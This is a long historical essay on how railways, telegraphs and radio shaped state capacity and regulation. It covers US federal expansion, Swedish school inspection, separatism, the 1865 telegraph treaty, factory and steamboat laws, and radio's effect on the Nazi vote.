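A government cannot easily see what its officials do in a distant town. In the early United States, some customs collectors undervalued imports to attract ships to their ports, since more ships brought them more fees. The Land Office inspected its branches only about once a year, leaving plenty of time for fraud. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to check the customs offices. *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026) calculates that an appraiser in a typical district needed about 148 hours of nonstop travel to visit every office and report to Washington. The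 railways of 1890 would have roughly halved that time.

Rulers who could not supervise officials usually appointed people they trusted, such as friends, relatives and party loyalists. When the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne became a customs surveyor in 1846, he asked to replace two inspectors with "firm friends of the administration". Sociologists call this kind of government patrimonial. It can grow only as fast as its leaders can find people they trust, and each new leader tends to dismiss the previous leader's friends. A bureaucracy, which hires on merit and keeps its staff, can grow much larger but needs closer supervision.

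Suppose a customs office in a remote port would bring in $1,000 a year after salaries, but preventing theft there would cost $1,200. The government will open the office only if it knows an honest person willing to live there. If a railway cuts the cost of supervision to $500, the government can hire any competent collector. But the railway might also bring enough trade to raise the office's income to $2,000, making it worth opening even at the old cost of supervision. Researchers have to separate these two effects to show that supervision mattered.

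Railways also carried troops. In 1863 the Russian government used the new line from St Petersburg to Warsaw to send soldiers against a Polish revolt. Railways could also give people in outlying regions a reason to remain part of the country, by joining local markets. But local people could use the new technology too. The son of a Swedish station master remembered that whenever the school inspector left the station, his father ran to the telephone to warn the schools.

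### Travel time to Washington

Mastrorocco and Teso digitized the US government's published employee lists from 1817 to 1905. They left out the army, the courts and the Post Office, so a county with only a post office counts as having no federal presence. By this count, the government had 917 employees in 1817, 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. Until 1859 it had staff in only about 15 percent of counties.

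They then estimated the travel time from each county to Washington in every decade. Railway companies preferred to build in growing places, so the study adjusts for the amount of track in each county. It also adjusts for market access, a measure of how cheaply a county could trade with the rest of the country. The remaining differences in travel time come mostly from distant lines that happened to shorten the trip to Washington.

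The Ohio counties of Medina and Adams got no track between 1840 and 1860, and their market access improved almost equally. But travel time to Washington fell by 20 percent from Medina and only 4 percent from Adams in the 1840s, then by 33 percent from Medina and 48 percent from Adams in the 1850s. If supervision matters, federal offices should have become more likely in Medina first and in Adams later.

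Across all counties, the adjustments cut the estimated effect of travel time by about half, but the effect remained large. Reducing travel time to Washington by one standard deviation raised the chance of a federal presence by 10 percentage points. Mastrorocco and Teso also tested travel times to eight other cities, including New York, Chicago and New Orleans. Shorter trips to these larger commercial centres had no effect, which suggests that shorter trips to Washington did not matter only because they brought business.

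If travel times to Washington had stayed at their 1820 level, the share of counties with a federal presence would have been 7.3 percentage points lower in the 1860s and 14.5 points lower by 1900. The second figure amounts to 404 counties, about a quarter of those that had a federal presence in 1905. These numbers imply that the actual share was then about 60 percent, so faster travel to Washington accounts for roughly a third of the rise since 1859. The total effect of railways could be larger, because this estimate excludes the federal expansion that came from railways making counties richer and more worth taxing.

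Most of the rise therefore had other causes. The most obvious is the Civil War of 1861–65, which Mastrorocco and Teso call a turning point. Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024) explains that the war shifted power from the states to Washington and left the federal government with debts it had to raise taxes to pay. This fits Tilly's argument about war and taxation. The war triggered federal growth, while faster travel made it practical to put the new tax offices in distant counties.

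### Trust and patronage

If railways helped because they made supervision easier, their effect should have been strongest for jobs that are hard to supervise. Shorter travel times did increase the number of managers and clerks in a county, but not the number of labourers, whose work is easier to check. They also increased the number of tax offices, where corruption was a constant risk, but had no significant effect on the number of War, Navy and Interior department offices.

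Mastrorocco and Teso found that, among counties with the same number of federal employees, those closer to Washington in travel time were more likely to have a manager. If faster travel had mainly helped Washington answer difficult questions from the field, managers would have been less common in those counties, because fewer decisions would have needed one on the spot.

The study also looked for signs that personal trust had become less important:

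- Turnover among managers and clerks was 10 percentage points lower where travel time was one standard deviation shorter. Turnover among other workers did not differ.
- Where travel time was one standard deviation longer, about twice as many employees shared a surname with someone in the same office, which suggests that more of them were relatives.
- After the Civil War, Washington hired relatively few people born in the former Confederate states. Where travel time was one standard deviation shorter, their share of federal jobs was 14 points higher. There was no such link before the war.

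The third result is the most persuasive, because the war gave the federal government a new reason to distrust one group, and the pattern appeared only afterwards. Surnames are a cruder measure. All three comparisons include only counties that already had federal employees, and railways helped determine which counties those were. Some of the differences may therefore reflect new offices opening in new places rather than changes at existing ones.

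There is less evidence on the telegraph. Kellogg Insight reports that a 2023 version of the study found similar results for the spread of telegraph lines.

### School inspectors in Sweden

An official who could reach a place by train might still have had little influence there. Sweden is a good test because its national government and its parishes wanted different schools. Priests mostly wanted children to learn the Lutheran catechism, while the government also wanted them to learn geography and history. A law of 1842 required every parish to provide schooling but let poorer ones use travelling teachers, who cost less than a permanent school. In 1861 parliament decided to appoint national inspectors, who could do little more than advise schools and criticize them in public reports. One inspector spent 262 days away from home in 1862, often in a horse-drawn carriage on terrible roads.

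Researchers compared 170 church districts in 1868, when the railway network was still incomplete. They counted a district as connected only if both it and the inspector's home district had a station. The share of children in permanent schools was about 17 percentage points higher in connected districts than in the others, before adjusting for other differences. The average across all districts was 35 percent.

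The researchers treat the effect on permanent schools as causal because three patterns suggest that the gap does not simply reflect railway towns being more modern. A station made little difference if the inspector had no station near home. Districts with planned but unbuilt lines had no clear advantage. A connection also mattered less if the inspector lived within 30 kilometres and could easily travel by horse. The causal interpretation seems reasonable, although data from a single year cannot show that schools changed after the trains arrived.

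Connected districts also taught geography and history to more children. But in the strictest test, chance could easily explain the difference, and the researchers are less confident that railways caused it.

### Railways and separatism

Between 1816 and 1945, railways often had the opposite political effect in regions where most people belonged to a linguistic minority. Political scientists mapped these regions across Europe, except in Britain and Ireland. They recorded the first demand for independence or autonomy by a nationalist organization, the start of any separatist civil war, and any successful secession. In an average year, about 1.1 percent of the regions experienced one of these events. A region's first railway raised the yearly risk by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly doubling the chance of separatist mobilization. Other estimates of the increase range from about 1.1 to 2.2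 points.

Governments may have built railways to regions where they already expected trouble. To account for this, the researchers simulated the network each country would have had if it had used its track to connect as many people as possible. When they used the simulated lines as an instrumental variable, the estimated effect was at least as large. The effect appeared soon after the first line opened and began to fade only after about fifty years. The evidence is clearer for separatist demands and civil wars than for successful secessions.

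Railways increased separatism most among large minorities and in countries that were poor or weak at raising taxes, especially the Russian and Ottoman empires. In very small minority regions, they seem to have reduced it. The effect depended little on how much a minority's language differed from the dominant one.

A railway could affect separatism in three ways. It could give a region access to national markets, which would make independence more expensive. It could bring the region closer to the capital, so that the state could build schools there and send police. Or it could connect the region's own towns, which would help activists meet and spread their ideas. The first two could also provoke resentment, for example if outsiders took the best jobs or the government suppressed the local language. The researchers used travel times to estimate each effect.

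| Improvement of one standard deviation | Change in the yearly risk of separatism |
|---|---|
| Faster travel to the capital | 0.79 points lower |
| Faster travel within the region | 0.34 points higher |
| Faster travel to the country's large cities | No clear change |

*Estimated effects of railway connections in minority regions, 1816–1945.*

These estimates are less secure than the main result because they depend more on the assumption that nothing else changed along with the connections. They help reconcile the main result with the American and Swedish evidence. Those studies measured connections between officials and the places they supervised, whereas the first line in a minority region often did more to link the region's own towns. Activists can also organize within months, while schools take a generation to change people's loyalties. A government could therefore gain control of local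 offices and still face a stronger independence movement.

The United States had experienced both effects by 1865. Before the Civil War, Southern railways increasingly linked the slaveholding states to one another in a regional network. Railways did not keep the country from splitting over slavery, though they did not cause that dispute.

### The new states of the 1860s and 1870s

Within about a decade of 1861, Italy and Germany unified, the United States defeated secession, and Japan replaced its semi-independent domains with a central government. The order in which railways, telegraphs and political change came was different in each country, so the two technologies may not explain all four outcomes.

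Japan is the clearest example of a state that centralized before it had railways. The Meiji Restoration took place in 1868, the new government abolished the domains in 1871, and the first railway opened in 1872. Railways then helped to strengthen the central state. Steamships, including those Perry brought, had helped to bring down the old order, and the new government used the telegraph against the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877.

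Italy unified without much help from railways. They carried French troops part of the way to the war of 1859, which began the process, but the south, which joined in 1860, had very few lines. Millward (2005), in *Railways and telegraph*, repeats an account that the southern king, Ferdinand II, banned tunnels as immoral and stopped trains from running at night. Garibaldi's volunteers invaded the south by steamship. After unification, according to Schram (1997), in *Railways and the formation of the Italian state in the nineteenth century*, the government interfered constantly with railway companies but could not make them viable. Schram also concludes that railways made only a limited contribution to a national market.

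Railways mattered most in Germany. In 1866 Prussia used five lines to bring its armies to the frontier, while Austria depended on a single main line, and Prussia's victory pushed Austria out of German politics. But railways amplified Prussia's advantage in a contest over German unification that was already under way. Most German states had joined a customs union in 1834, a year before the first German railway opened, and an elected assembly had tried and failed to unite the country in 1848–49.

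The telegraph shows even more clearly that connecting places did not determine their borders. Prussia's territory was so scattered that in 1848 it needed fifteen agreements with other German states to link Berlin to its own frontiers, according to *Paris, 1865* (2015), a history by the International Telecommunication Union. This was a practical argument for unification, but the states were able to cooperate without it. In 1850 Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony formed a telegraph union, which the Netherlands soon joined. Austria and the Netherlands stayed outside the German state founded in 1871.

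In the American Civil War, the Union had far more track than the Confederacy, which helped it supply its armies. Congress approved a railway to the Pacific in 1862, partly to tie California to the Union, so in this case politics led to the railway. Bonfatti and Facchini used close elections to show that governments were more likely to plan a state-funded line where the local representative supported them.

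Austria also had railways and telegraphs, but it decentralized in 1867, giving Hungary its own parliament and government. Germany became a federation, while Italy became a centralized state. One explanation is that most German states had effective governments that Prussia could leave in charge of local affairs, whereas most Italian states did not. These older institutions explain the form of the new countries better than their railways do.

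These cases suggest that railways and telegraphs mostly served projects that people had already begun. They may have affected the timing in Germany, where speed mattered in war. Their effect on administration was greater, but most of it came after the critical junctures.

### The International Telegraph Union

At first, telegraph lines stopped at national borders, and each country had its own equipment, rules and prices. In the early 1850s, a French clerk in Strasbourg wrote out each message for the neighbouring state of Baden and handed it across a table to a colleague, who translated it into German and sent it on.

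Governments began to solve these problems almost at once. ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements* dates the first truly international telegraph treaty to October 1849, when Prussia and Austria agreed to connect Berlin and Vienna. Austrian telegrams went first on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates. A western union led by France followed the German one in 1855. The two unions made overlapping agreements, so a telegram crossing Europe might be subject to three sets of rules.

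In March 1865 France opened a conference in Paris to replace these agreements with one treaty. Twenty states signed it that May and so created the International Telegraph Union. They adopted Morse code, set uniform charges and gave everyone the right to send international telegrams. Only 11 of the treaty's 63 articles were new, because the earlier unions had worked out most of the rules.

The conference moved quickly partly because it left out harder questions. Members promised to keep telegrams secret, but the ITU notes that they could still stop any message they considered dangerous to the state. France did not invite Britain, whose telegraphs belonged to private companies. Members refused to create a permanent commission, although three years later they agreed to a small office in Bern.

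Telegraph lines were operating in Britain, France, Belgium, Austria and Italy by 1847, so that year is a reasonable date for first wide use in Europe. Counting from then, the first response on messages between countries took two years and settlement took 18. A stricter date for the settlement is 1875, when a conference in St Petersburg simplified the treaty. That would make the lag 28 years. The simplified treaty remained unchanged until 1932, according to ITU, partly because it contained only general principles. ITU explains that technical experts could revise the detailed rules at separate meetings without reopening the treaty.

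Almost everyone gained from a common telegraph system, and no government had to give up territory or control of its own network. Disputes over railway rates took much longer to resolve, because lower charges for customers meant less income for the companies. The telegraph agreement did nothing to settle its members' political conflicts, although the French foreign minister called the Paris conference "a veritable Peace Congress". In the summer of 1866 Prussia and Italy went to war with Austria, and Prussia then annexed Hanover, even though all four had signed the treaty.

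## Why regulation came decades after industrialization

Rules to protect workers, passengers and consumers took longer than the telegraph treaty because someone had to pay for shorter hours or safer boilers. Britain had cotton mills for more than forty years before it passed a factory law with paid inspectors. The United States had railroads for 57 years before Congress regulated their rates. The first laws in both countries were often weak, and legislators took decades more to pass effective ones.

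### Factory laws without inspectors

Many early cotton mills stood beside remote streams where workers were scarce, so owners brought in pauper children as apprentices. The UK Parliament's *Factory Act 1802*, passed 12 years after cotton mills came into wide use, limited these apprentices to 12 hours of work a day. It left enforcement to local magistrates, who were supposed to appoint unpaid visitors to the mills.

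According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee found in 1819 that magistrates in many counties had at first appointed visitors to inspect mills, but that later appointments tailed off. The visitors rarely reported anything, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Visitors had little incentive to report, since they were unpaid and could make an enemy of a neighbour by reporting his mill. Parliament extended the limits to other children in later acts, but UK Parliament's own history notes that the 1831 act still had no enforcement procedures.

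In 1833 the first Parliament elected after the Reform Act passed a stronger law. According to the National Archives' *1833 Factory Act*, it banned work by children under nine, limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and those under 18 to twelve, and created posts for four factory inspectors. The inspectors drew government salaries and answered to the home secretary, so they depended much less on the goodwill of local mill owners. They could enter any mill and punish offenders, and Parliament learned from their regular reports where the law was failing.

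Four inspectors and their assistants had to cover roughly 3,000 mills, and they could not easily tell how old a child was. Doctors issued age certificates, but Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* notes that these did not keep children under nine out of the mills. England began civil registration of births only in 1837, so the first children with official birth records turned nine in 1846. Parliament set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in 1847. Employers got around the limit by working these groups in overlapping shifts until acts in 1850 and 1853 largely stopped the practice.

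### Exploding steamboats

The first national safety regulation in the United States dealt with steamboats. Robert Fulton began commercial service on the Hudson River in 1807, and about ten years later steamboats were running regularly on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. The boats' boilers sometimes exploded, scalding passengers or throwing them into the water. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848.

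Philadelphia's city council asked a panel of experts for advice on boiler explosions in 1817. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the panel could not explain the explosions but still recommended testing boilers and locking one safety valve against tampering. The state legislature ignored the proposal. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but these laws did little because they applied only to travel within each state.

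In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps sixty people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study boiler explosions. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Over several years the Institute's team ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team showed that a slow rise in pressure could be just as deadly as a sudden one, though many engineers had believed that only a sudden rise could burst a boiler. It also disproved a theory that water inside an overheated boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen.

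In July 1838 the U.S. Congress passed a law to protect the lives of steamboat passengers. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but did not say what test a boiler had to pass. Owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit, and because inspectors had no other pay for this work, they had a strong reason to please the owners. The act relied heavily on the courts. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, negligent crew members could get ten years' hard labour if a passenger died, and an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, found that victims brought few suits, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

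The U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats in 1852. Inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke a licence for negligence. Nine supervising inspectors, each on a salary of $1,500, oversaw the local boards.

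In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke argued that public anger and the efforts of scientists gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues dispute part of this account, because travel was becoming safer long before 1852.

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
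|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 7 | 71 | 277 |
| 1839–1852 | 11 | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 6 | 72 | 28 |

*Boiler explosions on the western rivers, calculated from Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures.*

A letter writer in Scientific American recalled that disasters "were constantly on the increase" before the 1852 law. Deaths had indeed risen, but traffic had grown even faster, so the risk to each traveller had fallen by two thirds.

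Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile fell by about 65 percent more than the existing trend would predict. New equipment may explain part of this drop. Around 1850, for example, many boats adopted a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while they were docked, which is when most explosions happened. But the researchers found no similar break from the trend when they tested 1848 or 1850 instead, so the law probably caused much of the drop. Projecting the earlier trend forward, they estimate that without the law the explosion rate would have been more than four times higher in 1853 but less than twice as high in 1860. If so, the law mainly sped up improvements that would have come anyway.

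Several things changed between the two laws. In 1849 the commissioner of patents published 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study, which had first appeared in an edition of 500. Both parties now had members who supported regulation. Western owners also wanted a new system in which the government would pay for inspections.

A Treasury agent complained in 1855 that the new service was "a body with nine heads", according to Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. Congress waited until 1871 to give it a single chief and authority over freight boats. The Treasury also installed an automatic warning device on hundreds of boats. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how engineers dismissed the device as "humbug" and forced the government to give it up by the early 1860s.

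### Railroads, trusts and food

American railroads began regular passenger service in 1830. By the 1870s farmers and small merchants were complaining that railroads overcharged them while giving secret rebates to large shippers. Several Midwestern states set maximum rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. A few months later Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which banned rebates, required "reasonable and just" rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission. In 1897 the Court ruled that the Commission had no power to set rates. Congress gave it that power in the Hepburn Act of 1906.

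The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited monopolization and agreements that restrained trade. Its main targets were trusts, which brought competing companies under common control, as Standard Oil had done in 1882. The act created no agency, so government lawyers had to take each case to court. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to break up a company that controlled nearly all American sugar refining, reasoning that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, a permanent body that could investigate firms and order them to stop unfair methods of competition.

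The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act* dates congressional inquiries into drug purity to the 1840s, but the problem grew as railroads carried processed food to customers who knew nothing about its makers. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated or mislabelled products from interstate trade. A separate law signed the same day required federal inspection of meat. Bettencourt calls the food and drug law ineffective in *Bread and Butter Policy* (2022). Congress replaced that law in 1938 with one that let officials specify what a food had to contain.

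| Conflict | First wide use | First national law | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours in British textile mills | 1790 | 1802 (12 years) | 1853 (63 years) |
| Boilers on western steamboats | 1817 | 1838 (21 years) | 1852 (35 years) |
| American railroad rates | 1830 | 1887 (57 years) | 1906 (76 years) |
| Processed food shipped by American rail | About 1880 | 1906 (26 years) | 1938 (58 years) |

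*Approximate delays between industrial technologies and their regulation.*

Counting state laws would shorten the American delays in the third column, to nine years in the case of steamboats. The settlement dates are judgments about when the main parties stopped arguing over whether to regulate and argued only over how.

### Four explanations for the delay

Lack of knowledge explains little of the delay in regulating steamboats. Nobody in 1817 knew why boilers exploded, but Philadelphia's experts recommended a pressure test anyway, and France already required a safety device in steamboat boilers while the Franklin Institute was still doing its experiments. Congress had the Institute's findings by 1837 and still passed a law that did not require a pressure test. Lack of knowledge explains even less of the delay in regulating factories. Parliament knew by 1819 that the 1802 act was failing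 but did not create inspectors for another 14 years.

A government may also know what to do but lack the officials to do it. Political scientist Stephen Skowronek's *Building a New American State* (1982) describes the nineteenth-century United States as a "state of courts and parties", in which judges settled disputes over business and parties filled government jobs with their supporters. Both judges and parties stood to lose power to a professional bureaucracy, so until about 1900 reformers could make only piecemeal changes to the old system. The book gives as one of its main examples the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose decisions the courts kept overturning.

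The 1838 steamboat law fits this description, because Congress gave the work to judges. Yet in 1852 Congress set up a working inspection service, when most counties had no federal office except a post office. The service needed inspectors only in a few dozen ports, most of which already had customs officers. Lack of capacity therefore seems to explain the slow regulation of railroads and food better than that of steamboats, because regulating railroads and food required officials to follow goods and prices across the whole country.

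Court doctrine and federalism (the division of power between the states and Washington) delayed some American laws. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. But the Court had confirmed Congress's power over interstate navigation in *Gibbons v. Ogden* in 1824, and Congress still took another 14 years to pass a steamboat law.

Britain is a useful comparison because no court there could strike down an act of Parliament. Hansard's *Boiler explosions legislation* records a question to a minister in July 1878 about boilers on land. Explosions had killed 416 people since a committee reported on the problem in 1871, and Parliament had still passed no law. The United States had no national law on factory boilers either, which shows that a country without federalism or hostile courts could wait just as long.

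Organized opposition affected every case, though it often weakened laws more than it prevented them. When the Treasury sent investigators to the rivers in 1830, steamboat owners refused to help and told them that explosions were none of the government's business. Opposition also best explains the form of the early laws. A legislature that faced both angry voters and powerful owners could satisfy both by passing a new rule with weak enforcement.

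### Why large firms may need inspectors

*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) proposes that the growth of firms made courts less effective. A government can let victims sue after an accident or send inspectors to check for precautions beforehand. Even a careless firm rarely has an accident, so damages must be very large to make carelessness unprofitable. Inspectors catch careless firms more often, so a smaller fine is enough. But a firm will spend money on bribes, political pressure or lawyers who delay the case for years if that costs less than the penalty.

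Let K be what a firm's precautions cost each year. The chance of an accident is P₁ without them and P₂ with them, and an inspector has a chance p of catching a firm that has not taken them. The smallest penalty that makes precautions worthwhile is:

- K / (P₁ − P₂) under strict liability, where the firm pays for every accident it causes
- K / P₁ under a negligence rule, where it pays only if it failed to take precautions
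- K / p under inspection

Suppose the chance of an accident is 10 percent without precautions and 2 percent with them, inspectors catch half of careless firms, and any firm can escape punishment by spending $5,000.

| | Small firm | Firm 10 times larger | Firm 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of precautions | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Penalty needed, strict liability | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
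| Penalty needed, negligence | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Penalty needed, inspection | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Systems that work | All three | Inspection only | None |

*Worked example from Glaeser and Shleifer's formulas.*

Inspectors in the model are no more honest than judges, since escaping either costs a firm the same. Inspection works on the middle-sized firm only because the fine is smaller than the cost of escaping it. But it forces every firm to take precautions, including firms where they would not prevent accidents. If a quarter of firms are of that kind, inspecting middle-sized firms is worthwhile only if an accident would do more than about $16,700 of damage. No penalty works on the largest firm, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a government in this position should either leave the market alone or make its officials harder to corrupt.

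American firms grew enormously. A large but incomplete survey in 1832 found 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000, while in 1917 there were 278 firms with assets above $20 million. Courts often failed the people these firms harmed. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing.

The theory fits the steamboats poorly. Small partnerships owned most of the boats, and lawsuits failed because owners had too little money, not too much. The legal scholar Steven Shavell had earlier argued that regulation is useful when offenders cannot pay for the harm they cause, which explains this case better. Glaeser and Shleifer reject his explanation for the period after 1887 because firms were getting richer by then.

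Timing is also a problem for Glaeser and Shleifer's model, since they acknowledge that large firms appeared years or even decades before reform. They suggest that reform could not come until enough voters worked for corporations or depended on railroads, and until the politics of the Civil War had faded. These suggestions are reasonable, but they are not part of the model.

*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects that firms can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither institution is better in general. The railroad case supports this, since companies that lost before the Commission could appeal to friendlier judges. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that an organized agency is harder to beat in court than an injured individual. The published version of their paper (Glaeser and Shleifer 2003) also allows for lawsuits and regulation working together.

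### Firms that wanted regulation

Regulated firms sometimes asked for the rules. Manufacturers first suggested factory inspectors to the commission of 1833, according to The Peel Web. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that owners of large steam-powered mills gained from that year's act because it hurt their water-powered rivals, which needed long hours to make up for days when streams ran low. Scientific American's *How a Chemist and His 'Poison Squad' Inspired the First Food Safety Regulations* mentions that the food manufacturer Henry Heinz supported the reforms of 1906. The historian Gabriel Kolko claimed in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroads wanted federal regulation to end price wars and protect them from harsher state laws.

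The economist George Stigler generalized such cases in 1971 into the theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Glaeser and Shleifer answer that business fiercely opposed the new laws of this period, and that firms' influence over regulators became a major concern only later. Both views are too broad, because firms in the same industry often disagreed. Eastern steamboat owners tended to oppose the 1852 law, while western owners supported much of it. In return, the western owners got a law that shifted the cost of inspections to the government and dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The law also made travel safer, so a law that firms helped to write could still benefit the public.

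### Accidents and scandals

Disasters strongly affected when laws passed. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 140 people, and Congress passed the first steamboat law within three months. But an explosion in New York harbour in 1824 had led only to a bill that failed, and the explosion of the *Helen McGregor* had led only to research. The *Sultana* exploded in 1865 with more than 2,400 people aboard, killing as many as 1,800, yet Congress did not reform the inspection service for another six years.

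The *Moselle* had more effect partly because the Senate had already passed a bill that January. Similarly, in February 1906 the Senate passed a food and drug bill, the same month that Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the Chicago meat industry, came out as a book. The House approved the bill in June, after months of public disgust. In both cases, a disaster or scandal helped a bill through its last stage after others had spent years preparing it.

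Neither response was proportionate to the risk. Langlois and colleagues calculate that steamboat explosions killed travellers at about the same rate as car accidents did for much of the twentieth century. Congress found it much harder to ignore an explosion that killed a hundred people in front of a city than a hundred separate deaths.

### One juncture or a long accumulation

Regulation as a whole grew too slowly to count as a critical juncture. Britain took half a century to settle factory hours, and the main American laws appeared one at a time between 1838 and 1938. Each law made the next easier by providing a model, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did for the Federal Trade Commission.

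The years from 1912 to 1914 are a better candidate for the turning point, at least for federal control of big business. In the 1912 presidential election, Theodore Roosevelt wanted to accept large corporations and have a powerful commission supervise them. Woodrow Wilson wanted to break up monopolies and restore competition, and the socialist Eugene Debs wanted the government to own the largest industries. Wilson won. In 1914 he signed the Clayton Act, which strengthened antitrust law, and a law creating the Federal Trade Commission, which was closer to Roosevelt's plan than to his own.

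## Broadcast radio and mass politics

Regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and Congress created a commission to regulate radio in 1927. About 40 percent of American families owned a set by 1930 and about 80 percent by 1940. Many people thought that radio had changed politics just as quickly. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and historians still disagree about how much his propaganda achieved.

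### Who could broadcast

Radio let one person speak to millions of people at once, in their own homes, including people who never read a newspaper. It also left less room for rivals than the printing press had. Anyone with enough money could set up another press, but two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Radios in the 1920s could also receive only a limited range of frequencies, so someone had to decide who could broadcast.

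The British Post Office avoided interference by licensing a single private company, the British Broadcasting Company, which radio manufacturers formed in 1922. The National Archives' *Letter to Lord Chancellor on the granting of a Royal Charter* (1926) explains that the licence was due to expire at the end of 1926, so the government asked a committee under the Earl of Crawford what should replace it. The committee proposed a public corporation. According to EBSCO's *British Broadcasting Corporation Is Chartered*, the new BBC began work on 1 January 1927 with a ten-year charter and five governors serving five-year terms. Listeners funded it through an annual licence fee. The BBC could not carry advertising or express opinions of its own, and until 1928 the government also barred it from broadcasting on controversial subjects.

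The United States had hundreds of private stations. A 1912 law, written mainly for ships, required the secretary of commerce to license almost anyone who applied. In 1926 a federal court ruled that he could not make stations keep to the frequencies he assigned. Within months, about two hundred new stations went on the air, and many older ones moved to better frequencies or raised their power. Reception in some cities became very poor as a result. The Radio Act of February 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission, which could license stations for up to three years if they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The act banned censorship and required a station that gave time to one candidate for office to offer the same terms to the others. The Communications Act of 1934 kept these rules and transferred them to a permanent Federal Communications Commission.

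In Germany the state was involved in radio from the start. The postal service and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924 (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015, *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*). A 1926 regulation banned political programmes. The government changed this policy in 1929, when ministers went on the air to oppose a referendum that the Nazis and other nationalists had forced against paying reparations for the First World War.

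| | Britain | United States | Germany before 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations | One public corporation | Hundreds of private owners | Regional companies under state control |
| Main income | Licence fee | Advertising | Licence fee |
| Who chose the speakers | The BBC, within government limits | Station owners and networks | Increasingly the government |

*Three ways of organizing radio around 1930.*

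### How German radio passed to the Nazis

From 1929 to 1932, German radio carried more and more speeches in support of the government and almost none by Nazis. During the July 1932 election campaign, government representatives appeared 16 times and Nazis three times. In the next campaign, that autumn, the Nazis did not appear at all.

The conservative chancellor Franz von Papen, who had little support in parliament, tightened the state's control of radio in the second half of 1932. His government put the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to broadcast a daily "Government Hour".

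On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor, which gave him control of the radio. Hitler, who had never been on the radio before, spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March. Nazi officials made 28 appearances in all, compared with four in the previous ten years, and they shut out every other party except their nationalist coalition partner. The Nazis needed no new law or transmitter to do this. They did not gain complete control of the stations until the autumn, months after the last competitive election.

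### Signal strength and the Nazi vote

Germany is an unusually good place to test how radio affects votes because the same stations opposed the Nazis in one election and supported them in another. Adena and colleagues predicted signal strength in each of 958 districts from the location and power of each transmitter. More households subscribed to radio where the signal was stronger. The researchers then compared changes in the Nazi vote, adjusting for population, distance from large cities, social makeup and the results of the 1924 election.

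Between 1928 and 1930, the Nazi vote share rose 1.8 percentage points less in districts where the radio signal predicted a subscription rate 8.2 points higher. Between November 1932 and March 1933, the same difference in predicted subscriptions was associated with a Nazi gain one point larger. The table shows what these estimates imply for the whole country.

| Election | Slant of radio | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
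|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Against the Nazis | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

*Estimated effect of radio on the Nazi vote, from Adena and colleagues.*

No district was without radio, so the last column extrapolates beyond the data. The results also depend heavily on statistical adjustments, because transmitters stood near large cities and much of Germany is too flat for hills to create enough random differences in reception. But signal strength was unrelated to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio carried no politics. The effect also changed direction between 1930 and 1933 when the researchers used signal strength from a single date for both elections. A permanent difference between districts, such as wealth, cannot easily explain that reversal.

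Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Districts where the Nazis had gained less before 1933 had more voters left for them to win, so some of the reversal may be the party catching up there. By March 1933 the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings, which would distort the comparison if the violence was worse in districts with good reception.

If the estimate for March 1933 is right, the Nazis and their nationalist partners would have fallen short of a majority without radio, winning about 49 percent of the vote instead of almost 52 percent, assuming that the lost votes went to other parties. However, Hitler was already chancellor, and with or without radio, the coalition lacked the two-thirds majority needed to pass the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without parliament.

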